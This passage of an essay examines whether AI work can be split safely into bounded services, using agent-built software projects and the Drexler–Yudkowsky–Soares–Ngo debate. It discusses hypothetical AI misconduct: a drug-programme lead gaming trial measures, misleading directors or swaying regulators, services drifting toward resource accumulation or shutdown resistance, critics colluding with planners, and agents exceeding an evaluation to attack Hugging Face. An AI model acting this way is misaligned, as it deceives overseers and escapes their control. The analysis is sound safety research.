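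At first, the agents divided much of the project by test. Compilers have large test suites, made up of many small programs with known results, so each agent could choose a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, the agents moved on to real programs, each taking a different one.

Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. This was "one giant task", as Carlini puts it, because the kernel either started or it didn't. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

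Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler that was known to work on the kernel. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. Suppose an agent has a selection of 100 files. If the kernel runs, the bugs must lie elsewhere. If it fails, the agent can compile half of those files with GCC instead and try again, and about seven rounds of halving will narrow the search to one file. Because each agent had a different selection, the agents could now find and fix different bugs at the same time.

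Even this left some bugs, because certain pairs of files worked separately but failed together. So the agents also had to search for those pairs.

The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, but it has large gaps. It uses GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because the agents' own code for that step was nearly twice the permitted size. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but couldn't.

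This is an Anthropic employee's account of an Anthropic model, but the code is public, so others can check it. According to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and called it a competent textbook implementation. Textbooks also explain how to divide a compiler into parts, and Carlini had specified some of the design himself. When the agents needed a division that wasn't in the textbooks or the tests, they failed to find one, and a person supplied it. His solution also relied on a finished compiler, and an unsolved problem would have no equivalent.

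### Translating half a million lines

Jarred Sumner had an even more complete guide to follow. He created Bun, a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs, and his *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company account too.

The original was 535,496 lines long, and Sumner wanted the new version to behave exactly the same, so the old code specified what every part should do. Bun's tests contained about a million checks and worked on both versions because they were written in a third language. Sumner split the work along the existing 1,448 Zig files.

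The files were not independent, however. A program must release each piece of memory exactly once, after every part has finished with it, and one file may use memory that another releases. Zig leaves much of this to the programmer, which had caused many of Bun's crashes, while Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes. Agents translating different files would have to agree on which code released each piece of memory. So before any translation began, Sumner had agents trace this for every relevant item and record the answers in a table for the others to use. He also spent about three hours working out general translation rules with Claude. The table and the rules served a similar purpose to Apollo's interface control documents.

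After a trial on three files, Sumner started the agents on the rest. Within about two minutes, they were undoing each other's work, because one agent's command to set aside or discard changes affected all the agents' files. He banned those commands and divided the work among four separate copies of the project, with 16 agents on each.

Two other agents reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they noticed that the program would release some memory while another component was still using it. The code had passed Rust's checks and looked reasonable.

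At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code per minute, but none of the first draft worked. They then had to make the parts compile together, get each command running and pass the tests. Sumner watched for recurring problems over most of the 11 days and usually changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He had expected the experiment to fail, but decided to adopt the new version once a large share of the tests passed. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

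### Research without an answer key

Neither Carlini nor Sumner needed the agents to work out what was worth building. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model was built for.

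Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and separate credits for running experiments. It could choose whether and how to divide the work with other agents. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty rented computers and wrote complete papers. Nearly all the researchers Kirgis and colleagues surveyed had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which didn't happen. But the authors gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

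Poor decisions about what to do next explain much of this. Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' early ones. One had planned 42 hours of exploration with three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method had shown some promising results. The other ran a few weak experiments, gave up on each of its ideas and wrote a paper concluding that the approach didn't work. The author who graded the paper objected that a few failed attempts can't establish that. Both agents spent less than half of their money.

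Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts and pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, even after up to fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have reconsidered the research. Kirgis and colleagues can't say how good the reviewer was, because it never saw a paper that deserved acceptance.

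Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had their own solutions in mind and knew that an AI system had written the papers. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. The researchers plan to test newer models. They didn't compare one agent with several, so the experiment doesn't show that dividing the work caused the failure. It shows that these agents did badly when they had to decide for themselves how to divide the work and which direction to take.

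Google's approach leaves more of that choice to a person. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a mathematician talks to a coordinator, which passes work to other agents. Its example is the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. The user wants to prove an upper limit on the size for a version with both left and right turns.

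The coordinator starts by asking which versions of the problem the user cares about and what would count as success. It then writes a research question and a list of goals. Once the user has corrected the wording and approved them, the coordinator assigns each goal to another agent, which can call on more specialized ones. In the example, one group searches the literature, another designs a method of calculation, and a third runs the calculation once the method is ready.

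Zheng and colleagues found that agents, like people in organizations, needed clear ways to report problems to those above them. In their system, a coordinator asks the user for help if the work stalls. The system also records failed attempts so that neither the user nor the agents repeat them.

Google reports that early users solved some open problems with the system. The company also reports a score of 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That was a record in May 2026, but other systems have since beaten it. The score is little evidence of how well the system chooses goals, because the benchmark supplies the questions.

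### Does success depend on a ready-made split and check?

| Work | Who chose the split | How the agents could check their work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | The orchestrator | By comparing several sources | Much better than one agent |
| Making items in Minecraft | The orchestrator | By looking at the game | Much worse than one agent |
| Tower of Hanoi | The researchers | By voting | Every move correct |
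| C compiler | The agents, from a list of tests, then Carlini | With tests, then GCC | A working compiler with gaps |
| Translation of Bun | Sumner, from the existing files | With Rust's compiler and Bun's tests | Good enough for Sumner to adopt |
| AI research papers | The agent | With AI reviewers | Both rejected |

The longest projects that succeeded had work that was already divided into parts and a reliable way to check the results, and the research papers had neither. Six cases are too few to establish this pattern as a rule. People choose projects with good tests partly because they can tell whether those projects worked, and companies are more likely to write about their successes. An original research question may also be harder than a translation, no matter who divides it.

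People don't always have to decide how to divide a task. In the financial tasks, the orchestrators separated news from company filings without being told to, though models could have learned this familiar division from analysts' reports. An automatic check isn't enough by itself to give groups an advantage. Agents fixing software bugs could run tests, but groups of them did no better than single agents.

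The compiler is the best evidence that it matters how a task is split and how the work is checked, because Carlini's agents stalled and then recovered once they had the test with GCC, while the goal stayed the same. The test gave each agent both a separate part of the kernel and a way to check whether that part was correct, so we can't tell from this case which of the two mattered more.

The information a check provides seems to matter as much as having a check. When the kernel failed, an agent could trace the fault to a particular file. The reviewers of the research papers could point to an unconvincing experiment, but the agent couldn't learn from this which experiment would be better or whether to ask a different question.

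Researchers could test this by giving a new set of agents the same questions along with the original authors' plan, which would list the experiments to run, the data to use, and what each experiment was supposed to settle. If those agents wrote good papers, the first agents had mainly lacked a good way to divide the problem. If they failed again, the individual pieces also needed judgment that the agents didn't have.

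## Must some part of the system still search without limits?

The agents whose research papers the experts rejected could run experiments, but they made poor decisions about what to do next. In most of the successful projects, a person made those decisions. If AI services are to solve hard problems with little human help, one of them will have to decide what to do next, and people disagree about what that service would be like.

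Nate Soares framed the objection to Drexler's proposal as a dilemma in 2022. If developers split an AI system into services, either the services lack what Soares calls the heart of intelligence and are irrelevant to the hardest problems, or one service has enough of it to contain the whole alignment problem, which is how to get a very capable system to pursue what its makers intended. In the second case, splitting the system would hide the dangerous planner inside a service, not remove it.

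Soares wrote this in a post that briefly reviewed many research plans, and said he wasn't trying to argue for his views in full. He didn't define the heart of intelligence there. Eliezer Yudkowsky's conversations with other researchers in late 2021 give a better idea of what it might be.

### Yudkowsky on the danger of strong searches

In the first of these, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how much an AI system could do before it became dangerous. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought a system might understand the world much better than people do while being worse at pursuing goals in it. Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Whatever skills the system learns for driving red cars will also work for blue ones. He thinks scientific research and gaining power overlap in a similar way, because both involve searching for actions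 whose results score highly.

He didn't think every impressive result requires such a search. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, seemed to him to work by combining a huge number of memorized shallow patterns. He thought a system of shallow patterns might even prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, if it had a wide memory and searched deeply enough. Science was harder, he and Ngo suggested, for several reasons:

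- People have to understand and judge the answer, whereas a computer can check a formal proof.
- A scientist makes up hypotheses about the real world, so the system has to model that world.
- A scientist also thinks up experiments, which means searching for arrangements whose results would distinguish one hypothesis from another.

Yudkowsky suspected that simply enlarging GPT-3 would not produce a system that could do all this. The models that wrote Carlini's compiler developed from the same approach, but their developers also reward them for succeeding at long tasks, so their progress isn't clear evidence for or against his suspicion.

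Ngo then asked about a planner that only writes plans for people to read. Yudkowsky couldn't see why that would make it safe. If a system designs a microscopic machine, it makes no obvious difference whether the system emails the DNA sequence to a laboratory itself or a person retypes it into an email. He asked Ngo to imagine a time machine that emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. The time machine has no mind, but its outputs would include instrumental strategies, because those strategies do lead to more paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from the strength of the search and from what the plan does when someone follows it.

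Ngo next suggested a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer, but pointed out that anyone could describe the actual situation to it and get a dangerous plan without changing anything else.

Yudkowsky judged all these suggestions against an extreme task, in which an AI system has between three months and two years to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His stand-in for such a feat was a swarm of microscopic machines that would melt the chips used for AI, though he said he didn't plan to do that. Finding a new medicine is a much smaller task, so someone could accept most of what Yudkowsky says and still expect bounded services to be good at it.

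Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky continued the discussion that November. Shah agreed that plans with very large effects require reasoning about consequences, but he was more hopeful. He thought that imperfect precautions could still raise the level of intelligence at which disaster becomes likely. For example, a written plan can cause a catastrophe only if it is too complicated for the people following it to see where it leads. He also thought that training might give the system a good enough goal without much special effort, and that people would coordinate to avoid some of the greatest risks.

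Yudkowsky asked what a safe, narrow system could do for research on AI safety. Shah suggested one that labels what each part of a neural network responds to, one that rewrites the network as a readable program, and one that looks for inputs that make it misbehave. All three jobs are plausible bounded subtasks. Yudkowsky answered that people had always planned to try such things and that he didn't expect them to be enough. Their disagreement was mostly about how hard the problem was.

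### Drexler's answer

Drexler doesn't deny that open-ended planners are dangerous. In 2023 he wrote that he assumed the importance of that concern, and wanted people to consider other ways of organizing powerful AI as well. He called the alternative an open agency. It treats planning as a service and divides the planning itself:

1. People state a goal, a budget and a deadline.
2. Several AI systems with different training and knowledge propose competing plans.
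3. Other systems predict the results of each plan and compete to find flaws in it. They keep no memory of earlier rounds.
4. People choose a plan or reject them all. They release enough money and authority for the next step only.
5. Separate services carry out that step, and people compare the result with the prediction before going further.

A good deal depends on how developers score the proposals. If they reward a system whenever people accept its plan, it will learn to write persuasive plans. Drexler would instead score each plan by the results it would probably have if people accepted it, so that being persuasive doesn't raise the score. He would also lower the score for resource use and side effects. He admits that competition between suppliers may still favour advice that sounds good.

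Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis supports Drexler's claim that a service with a budget and a deadline has no use for lasting power. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and Drexler points out that this includes limited goals.

Soares expects AI systems to pick up much of their ability while they work, in the way that people get their technology from their culture instead of their genes. A service that learned this way might become able to do more than the job its developers tested it for. Drexler replies that learning can be separated from doing in software. A company can train a model, stop the training, and run copies that learn nothing lasting from their work.

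By 2023, he saw part of this picture confirmed in language models, because one general model could translate, summarize and write code as separate services. He also worried about them, because a language model may have no fixed goal of its own but can readily play the role of a system that plans to conquer the world if someone's instructions suggest it. The model has no built-in limits, so safety has to come from its assignment and the checks around it.

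This answer to Soares still allows a wide search, because the systems that propose plans may consider almost anything. Drexler relies on those systems having no power to act, and on other systems and people catching any harmful plan. If nobody can recognize such a plan, Yudkowsky's remark about the email applies.

Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, gives a reason to think that recognizing good plans won't be enough. Raemon suggests that most of the possible plans for curing cancer would involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of doing that would ignore things people care about, because human values take a lot of information to specify. People would have to read a great many plans to find a good one. But nobody can count such plans, and what "most" means depends on how one weights them.

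One commenter on the post calculated that if one plan in 100 million is good and a person needs ten hours to judge each, finding a good one takes a billion hours, or over 100,000 years. Another replied that people can say which of two bad plans is better, and that systems can learn from such comparisons. An AI system had already learned to do a backflip this way. Training on comparisons would make good plans much less rare, but the system would also learn to exploit any mistakes the judges made consistently.

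Releasing resources one step at a time addresses a different problem. Soares observed in the same discussion that nobody can write a complete plan for experimental research, because each experiment depends on the results of the last. Twenty experiments with three possible outcomes each have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of results. A usable plan must at some point include an instruction to think again, and people then have to trust whoever does the thinking. In an open agency, thinking again means another round of proposals. With five proposals at each of 20 steps, people would review 100 in total. But they would never review the whole course in advance, so a series of sensible steps could lead to an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

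In David Dalrymple's open agency architecture, a related proposal from late 2022, one component still has to be a very powerful searcher. He would keep it inside a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world. People would specify which outcomes are unacceptable, the searcher would look for a strategy that avoids them in the model, and a simpler program would check a proof that the strategy does so before anyone used it. Soares would be right that one part contains a powerful search, but people would have to trust the model rather than the searcher. A strategy that is provably safe in the model could still be dangerous if the model left out something important.

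### Ngo's doubts, and his optimism

Ngo has argued both for and against Drexler's position. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) wrote that a more powerful service is harder to make safe on its own, while less powerful services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. This resembles Soares's dilemma, but Ngo describes a matter of degree, so there could be a level of power at which services are both useful and safe.

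His example of a task that resists division was writing the comments themselves. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and it changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could form that impression while another wrote the essay. He accepted that a powerful AI system might have separate parts, but he doubted that people could specify the parts and their interfaces as well as an unrestricted training process could. A part wouldn't count as a service just because it did some useful computation, since by that standard each lobe of the human brain would be one.

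Ngo was also concerned about the service that combines the others to do new tasks. It would need to know a lot about the world and run long enough to carry out and monitor complicated plans. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. He guessed that Drexler would divide this service into bounded services too, in which case they would really disagree about how well the divided version could compete.

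In a 2021 document written for his debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo gave more weight to what limited systems had achieved. Chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and protein folding had each seemed to require something close to general intelligence, but programs without it had mastered them all. He expected this pattern to continue until AI systems were better than people at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science.

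The pattern has not held in quite that form, because the models that now write compilers can also discuss history and plan a holiday. But their assignments can still be bounded, and Ngo thought the kind of training mattered too. He assigned most of his probability of catastrophe to systems trained in open-ended environments rather than on limited tasks. Yudkowsky said he would agree with a version of part of this argument, but that it depended entirely on the tasks being bounded. That is close to Drexler's view of what makes a service safe. Yudkowsky still objected that he knew of no set of bounded questions whose answers would be enough to save the world.

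### What is the system searching over?

In the discussion of Raemon's post, Ngo applied the argument about curing cancer to other tasks. It fails for beating a chess grandmaster, which computers do safely, but seems right for taking over the galaxy. Ngo asked what puts curing cancer on one side or the other. A commenter suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, is hard but isolated, while founding a billion-dollar company is hard and closely involves the real world. Ngo asked why the line should fall there and not at tasks half or ten times as hard.

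It helps to ask what the system is choosing between. The debate uses "search" for at least three activities:

- **Design search** looks for an idea, object or explanation that does well inside a model, such as a molecule that fits a protein.
- **Division search** looks for ways to split a project into subtasks, and to change the split when it fails.
- **Action search** looks for things to do in the world to bring about a result. If nothing limits it, the options include actions that affect the system's own budget, its off-switch and the people who judge its work.

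A planner's options are actions, so Yudkowsky is right that it is still doing action search even if it only writes its plans on paper. The measure of success also matters. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah says that an agent seems goal-directed if it searches over actions and picks the best one by some measure, but makes an exception for an agent that picks actions beginning with the letter A.

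Design search can be enormous without being dangerous. Another commenter on Raemon's post imagined a computer with unlimited power that simulates every possible arrangement of 100 atoms to find the smallest working logic gate. This search would be far larger than any real one, but 100 atoms can't contain a scheming machine. If the computer tried much larger arrangements, the winning design might include a computer running a dangerous program. So safety depends on whether people can understand the output, as well as on whether the search stays inside a model.

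Zvi Mowshowitz, another participant, says that restricting a chess program to legal moves makes it safe for a similar reason. A person who had to beat a champion program would have no such limit, and would get a better program instead of spending years learning chess.

### A drug programme, role by role

Suppose a company wants a pill that slows scarring in the kidneys. It plans to block an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) that is unusually active in scarred tissue. AI services do all the jobs in the table, while human directors control the money and a public regulator decides whether patients may receive the drug. The first molecule works well in a dish, but mice that receive it scar as badly as those that don't.

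| Role | What it searches over | Kind of search | What it does after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist | Causes of the disease and proteins to block | Design | Suggests why the drug failed |
| Chemist | Molecules that block the enzyme | Design | Changes the molecule, or starts on another protein |
| Laboratory operator | Ways to schedule the approved tests | Action, from a fixed list | Runs the next tests |
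| Safety scientist | Ways the molecule could do harm | Design | Checks any new molecule or combination |
| Buyer | Approved suppliers and prices | Action, from a fixed list | Orders different materials |
| Trial designer | Doses, patients and measurements | Design, with effects on people | Waits, or plans for different patients |
| Programme lead | Which jobs to create, in what order, and when to stop | Division | Gives the directors new options |

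The biologist suggests three explanations. The drug may not reach the kidney (50% likely), another enzyme may take over the blocked one's work (30%), or the enzyme's activity may be a result of the scarring and not its cause (20%). Testing these would cost $20,000, $60,000 and $500,000 respectively. If exactly one explanation is true and every test gives a clear answer, the cheapest test settles the matter half the time. Otherwise the second test shows which of the remaining two is true. The expected cost is

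$20,000 + 0.5 × $60,000 = $50,000

Starting with the most expensive test would cost about ten times as much. Yudkowsky considered planning experiments one of the dangerous parts of science, but in this case it is a short calculation over three options.

The list may be incomplete, however. For example, the treatment may have begun too late, after most of the scars had formed. No fixed list would include every possible explanation, so the biologist's search is open-ended in one sense. But it is a search for explanations, and none of them is a reason to acquire more computers.

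Each explanation has different consequences for the division of labour. If the drug doesn't reach the kidney, the chemist can redesign it and everyone else's job stays the same. If another enzyme takes over, the programme may need two drugs. These could be harmful in combination even if each is safe alone, so the chemists designing them have to coordinate. If treatment began too late, the company needs a diagnostic test to find patients earlier and a new group to develop it. If the enzyme isn't a cause at all, the lead may have to recommend closing the programme.

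The programme lead therefore needs wide knowledge and has to consider jobs that nobody had thought of when the work began. Whether this leads to an unlimited action search depends a lot on the assignment. If the directors ask for the three best ways to continue, with their costs and chances of success, and for an honest estimate of the value of stopping, the lead can answer without considering its own future. But if the assignment is "get a kidney drug approved", closing the programme counts as failure, and the same lead could improve its chances by measuring something easier to change than kidney function, leaving frail patients out of the trial, playing down the result in mice or winning over officials at the regulator. The lead would then be treating the people who judge the work as part of the problem to be solved.

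The trial designer also needs oversight. Carrying out a flawed design may hurt patients before anybody finds the mistake, so an outside body has to approve the design, however carefully the company has divided its own work.

### Where the dilemma holds

Soares has a strong argument if "the heart of intelligence" means searching over actions without limits. A service that did this well would be the planner that people fear, and calling it a service wouldn't make it less dangerous. But no role in the drug programme required such a search, so services that don't search this way may still be relevant to problems like that one.

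Division search is harder to dismiss, since the programme would fail without it. The people who led Apollo and the classification of finite simple groups had to consider the whole project, but not every means of gaining influence. Their record suggests that division search can be limited and still be good enough. Yudkowsky's comparison with cars supports a different conclusion. A lead that can predict how six groups will react to a new plan can probably also predict how the directors will react to a misleading report, so training a system to do one may teach it to do the other.

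That argument is convincing about ability, but a system doesn't have to use every ability it has. Ngo suggested that developers might train a system to spend 99% of its thinking on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plans. Yudkowsky replied that a designer of microscopic machines that spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators would be lethal. He is surely right about that designer, because one hidden feature in an unreadable design could be enough to kill them. A programme lead that hands over a short list of options can do less harm with the same 1%. It could steer the directors toward a worse drug, but the next experiment might expose the mistake. The risk therefore also depends on how much harm the outputs can do before anyone understands them.

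Drexler expects training on bounded tasks to remove behaviour that the tasks don't reward. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against relying on this, because OpenAI's agents went far outside the limited evaluation they were given. But the evaluation was about breaking into computers, so the agents were already searching for ways around barriers. The attack is weaker evidence about how a service that plans drug research would behave.

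Some of the limits that made earlier systems safer may also disappear without anybody deciding to remove them. Ngo described a system that could do good science for a few days but lost track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to keep going. Yudkowsky agreed that deliberately limiting how much a system keeps in view was an obvious precaution, though not enough to make it safe. He noted that one language model trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens also worked on passages of about 4,000. METR has found that the length of the tasks systems can handle is growing quickly. Developers who want a programme lead to forget its last assignment will increasingly have to design it to forget.

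So the dilemma depends on two claims, that somebody has to plan the whole project and that training a system to plan projects well will usually lead it to plan ways around the people in charge. Yudkowsky thinks the second is true by default, Drexler thinks good engineering can prevent it, and we can't tell from their arguments alone which is more likely.

### Will agents replace services anyway?

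Even if bounded services can solve hard problems safely, companies may prefer AI systems that act on their own. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that such systems will outcompete tools that only advise, for two reasons. The first is economic, since a tool has to wait for a person to approve each step. The second is that a system learns more, and so becomes more intelligent, when it chooses which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time than when it has to take whatever people give it.

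Ngo expected similar pressure on Drexler's services. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's advice, or on how another system carries it out, shareholders have little reason to keep paying the executive. The company might then combine its services into one system and tell it to maximize shareholder value, which is an unbounded goal. According to Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and thought it a more relevant threat than the others. Ngo also expected unified agents to overtake systems of services eventually, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and try harder to improve themselves. He didn't think the world could rely on countries agreeing not to build them.

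Drexler replied in 2019 that a single general agent offers nothing valuable that a set of services can't provide, and that people can guide and monitor AI research without approving every step. Four years later, he still saw no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents would be more useful or safer, but language models had made them easier to build than he had expected, and he thought people would probably build them.

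Part of Gwern's argument is compatible with bounded services. A system can choose its own experiments from a list, within a budget, and learn faster as a result. The biologist and the programme lead did something like this after the mice failed. Many of today's AI agents do limited jobs, so the spread of agents isn't by itself evidence that companies are giving them unlimited goals.

The argument about speed is stronger in fields where each step of a project is short. Suppose directors take two days to approve each step. If a step takes an AI system an hour, approval makes the project 49 times as long, and a rival that skips it will win easily. If each step is a three-month study in mice, approval adds only about 2%. A drug company would gain little by removing its directors from the decisions, and the regulator would still want to see the results. Software companies are under much more pressure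 to do without approval, and so are AI companies when they use AI to develop its successors, because many of their experiments finish within hours.

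## Can a system of limited parts pursue ends that no part has?

Even if a company resists the pressure to merge its AI services and keeps each one bounded, the services together could still keep acquiring computers and become hard to switch off. Whether this can happen depends on how their outputs combine into the behaviour of the whole system. Philosophers have studied a simple version of that question in courts and committees.

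### A verdict that most of the judges reject

Three judges have to decide whether a man owes compensation for an injury. He is liable only if his negligence caused the harm and he had a duty of care toward the victim.

| | Did he cause the harm? | Did he have a duty of care? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

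If the judges vote on liability, the defendant doesn't have to pay. If they vote on each of the two questions and apply the law to the results, he does, although two of the three judges think he isn't liable.

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives a more extreme case. Three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each condition, so a chairperson who took votes only on the conditions would announce that the workers had approved the sacrifice.

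Such conflicts need not be rare. Each judge can answer the two questions in four ways. If these are equally likely and the three judges decide independently, the conflict arises in 6 of the 64 combinations, or about 9%. The figure approaches 25% as the number of judges grows. Real judges hear the same evidence, so this is only a rough guide.

Better voting rules can't remove the problem entirely. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule that gives all voters equal weight and treats all questions alike can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions, whatever consistent views the voters hold. Pettit thinks many groups respond by keeping their positions consistent even when most members reject one of them, so earlier decisions commit the group to later ones. He concludes that such groups are agents in their own right, with minds distinct from their members'.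 *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* uses an empirical test to dispute this, and argues that the dilemma is about institutional design and has no bearing on whether groups have minds.

An AI company can face this problem in practice whether or not that dispute is settled. Suppose its policy is to rent more computers for a project if the project is late, more computers would help and there is money to pay for them. Three reviewing services vote on each condition. If each reviewer rejects a different condition, as the workers did, every condition passes two to one and the company rents computers that every reviewer would have advised against.

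The error also goes in only one direction, which depends on the policy. When a policy requires several conditions together, voting on each condition separately can approve something that most reviewers would reject. It can't reject something that most would approve, because a majority that accepts the conclusion also accepts every condition. When any one condition is enough, the vote can err only toward rejection. The wording of a policy can therefore make a company consistently more willing to acquire things than its reviewers are. This bias is still far from a plan to gain power, since it is the same whether the company is renting computers or buying chairs.

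### Do organizations keep themselves alive?

Resisting shutdown is a more worrying tendency, and many people believe organizations have it. *Are Government Organizations Immortal* (Kaufman, 1976) examined the common opinion that government agencies hardly ever die, and found that only 27 of 421 American federal agencies had ended.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, explains why this figure is too low. Kaufman compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973, so he missed any agency created and abolished between those years. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be less durable. Lewis followed agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and reports that 62% had ended by 1997, although his count of 251 out of 426 is 59%. The risk of termination rose when an agency's political opponents gained power. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning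 from Rare Events*, report that it peaked about five years after an agency began.

The work often continued after the agency ended. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. Lewis notes that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorized it. So although agencies end much more often than Kaufman thought, their activities may not. This matters for AI because a company that switches off one AI service and gives its work to another hasn't reduced what the whole system does. If the company can no longer pay its staff or ship its goods without the services, its managers will be reluctant to stop them even if no service resists.

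Organizational ecologists, who study populations of organizations much as biologists study species, think an agency's survival depends less than people suppose on its officials' efforts to keep their jobs. They argue that leaders rarely know enough or act quickly enough to adapt their organizations, so most change happens as new organizations appear and old ones disappear. In their view, the survivors have features that suited their circumstances, even if nobody chose those features to help the organization survive.

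*Does organizational adaptation really matter* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) examined 142 independent federal agencies, 74 of which had ended by 2011. Agencies that changed their missions before legislators required it were more likely to end, while those that kept their missions unchanged were not clearly safer. Agencies that changed in response to new legislation seemed to survive best. Some agencies may have rewritten their missions because they were already in trouble, so the changes may not have caused the endings. Still, these results give little support to the idea that organizations last because far-sighted people inside them plan for survival.

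Selection without any such plan could also make AI services accumulate resources. Suppose half of a company's services request exactly the computing time they expect to need and finish on schedule 80% of the time. The other half request 20% more than they expect to need and finish on schedule 95% of the time. Each month the manager replaces every service that was late with a copy of one that was on time. After ten months, about 85% of the services request the extra time. None of them has the goal of getting computing time for its own sake, and the manager only wanted the work done on time.

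The manager could reverse this by judging cost as well. The exact services would then have a slight advantage, because they use 1.25 units of budget per job finished on schedule and the others use 1.26. A small change to the manager's rule can change which way the whole system drifts, but somebody has to notice that the rule is causing the drift.

### Good people in a bad machine

Yudkowsky raised a more general doubt in 2018, when he set Christiano the calculus challenge. He called Christiano's tree of one-day workers a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a person who speaks only English sits in a room and answers messages in Chinese by following written rules for handling the symbols. The person gives good answers without understanding them. Yudkowsky added that if the messages were about ordering dinner, the person's own taste in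 food wouldn't affect the order.

The same would be true of the good intentions of people operating a Turing machine by hand. Even if they could write a different symbol whenever they liked, they wouldn't know which symbol would prevent harm. In his view, people can apply their values only to what they understand. A system may understand things that none of its workers do, so it doesn't automatically inherit their values. He wanted Christiano to say what further assumption would make the whole system safe.

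Christiano agreed that good parts aren't enough, but replied that a system becomes harmful because of "specific optimization pressures". These are processes that favour outcomes that score well on some measure, and so find harmful outcomes that score well. He planned to start with weak agents that contained no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat.

Yudkowsky gave an example of how this might happen anyway. A very large tree of workers might end up searching for whatever its workers approve of. If that search was much cleverer than the workers, it would find ways to trick them into approving. Christiano accepted that this could happen and that it would leave them with the problem they started with. They still disagreed about whether people could make such a tree more capable without creating a search of this kind.

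Christiano's reply gives designers something definite to look for, unlike the claim that the whole may differ from the parts. At the company with the late services, the manager's rule for dropping them creates the type of pressure he described. Nobody introduced that rule to search for greedy services, so a designer who checked only for deliberate optimization would miss it.

### Messages that win on the way up

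Wentworth's worry about persuasive messages in HCH concerns another pressure that can arise without anyone designing it. A worker might reply, for example, that the person at the top urgently needs to know something unrelated to the question. At each level, the messages that win attention are the ones people most want to repeat, whether or not they are true.

Suppose that a thousand workers at the bottom of Christiano's ten-level tree (one in a million of those at that level) send such messages, and that each worker above them passes on one of the ten answers received. Eight people in turn must pass a message on before it reaches the person at the top.

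| Chance that each person passes the message on | Expected number that reach the top |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10, the same as any other answer | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.015 |
| 1 in 2 | About 4 |

These figures ignore cases where two such messages compete. With the highest chance, about four of the ten answers that reach the top are such messages, although only one worker in a million sent one. Halving the chance at each level makes them about 256 times rarer, so moderately good checking would help a lot.

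The difficult part is whether the workers can check that well. One participant suggested letting them run experiments, so that false messages would fail a test. Wentworth expected people to avoid tests that might prove them wrong, by reflex and without bad intent, and thought the most successful messages would come from those who hid contrary evidence. Another participant proposed spending 90% or even 99% of the tree's work on supervision and on improving how people reason. Wentworth answered that the tree would have to do this work too, and that it seemed about as hard as the original problem.

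The shared goals that Dai emphasized don't remove this problem by themselves, because the calculation doesn't depend on any worker wanting the wrong thing.

### Would the parts collude?

The parts might also work together on purpose. Drexler's open agency relies on some AI systems to find flaws in others' plans. This approach fails if the critics and the planners cooperate against the people they work for. In 2022, he argued that designers can prevent this, and listed conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

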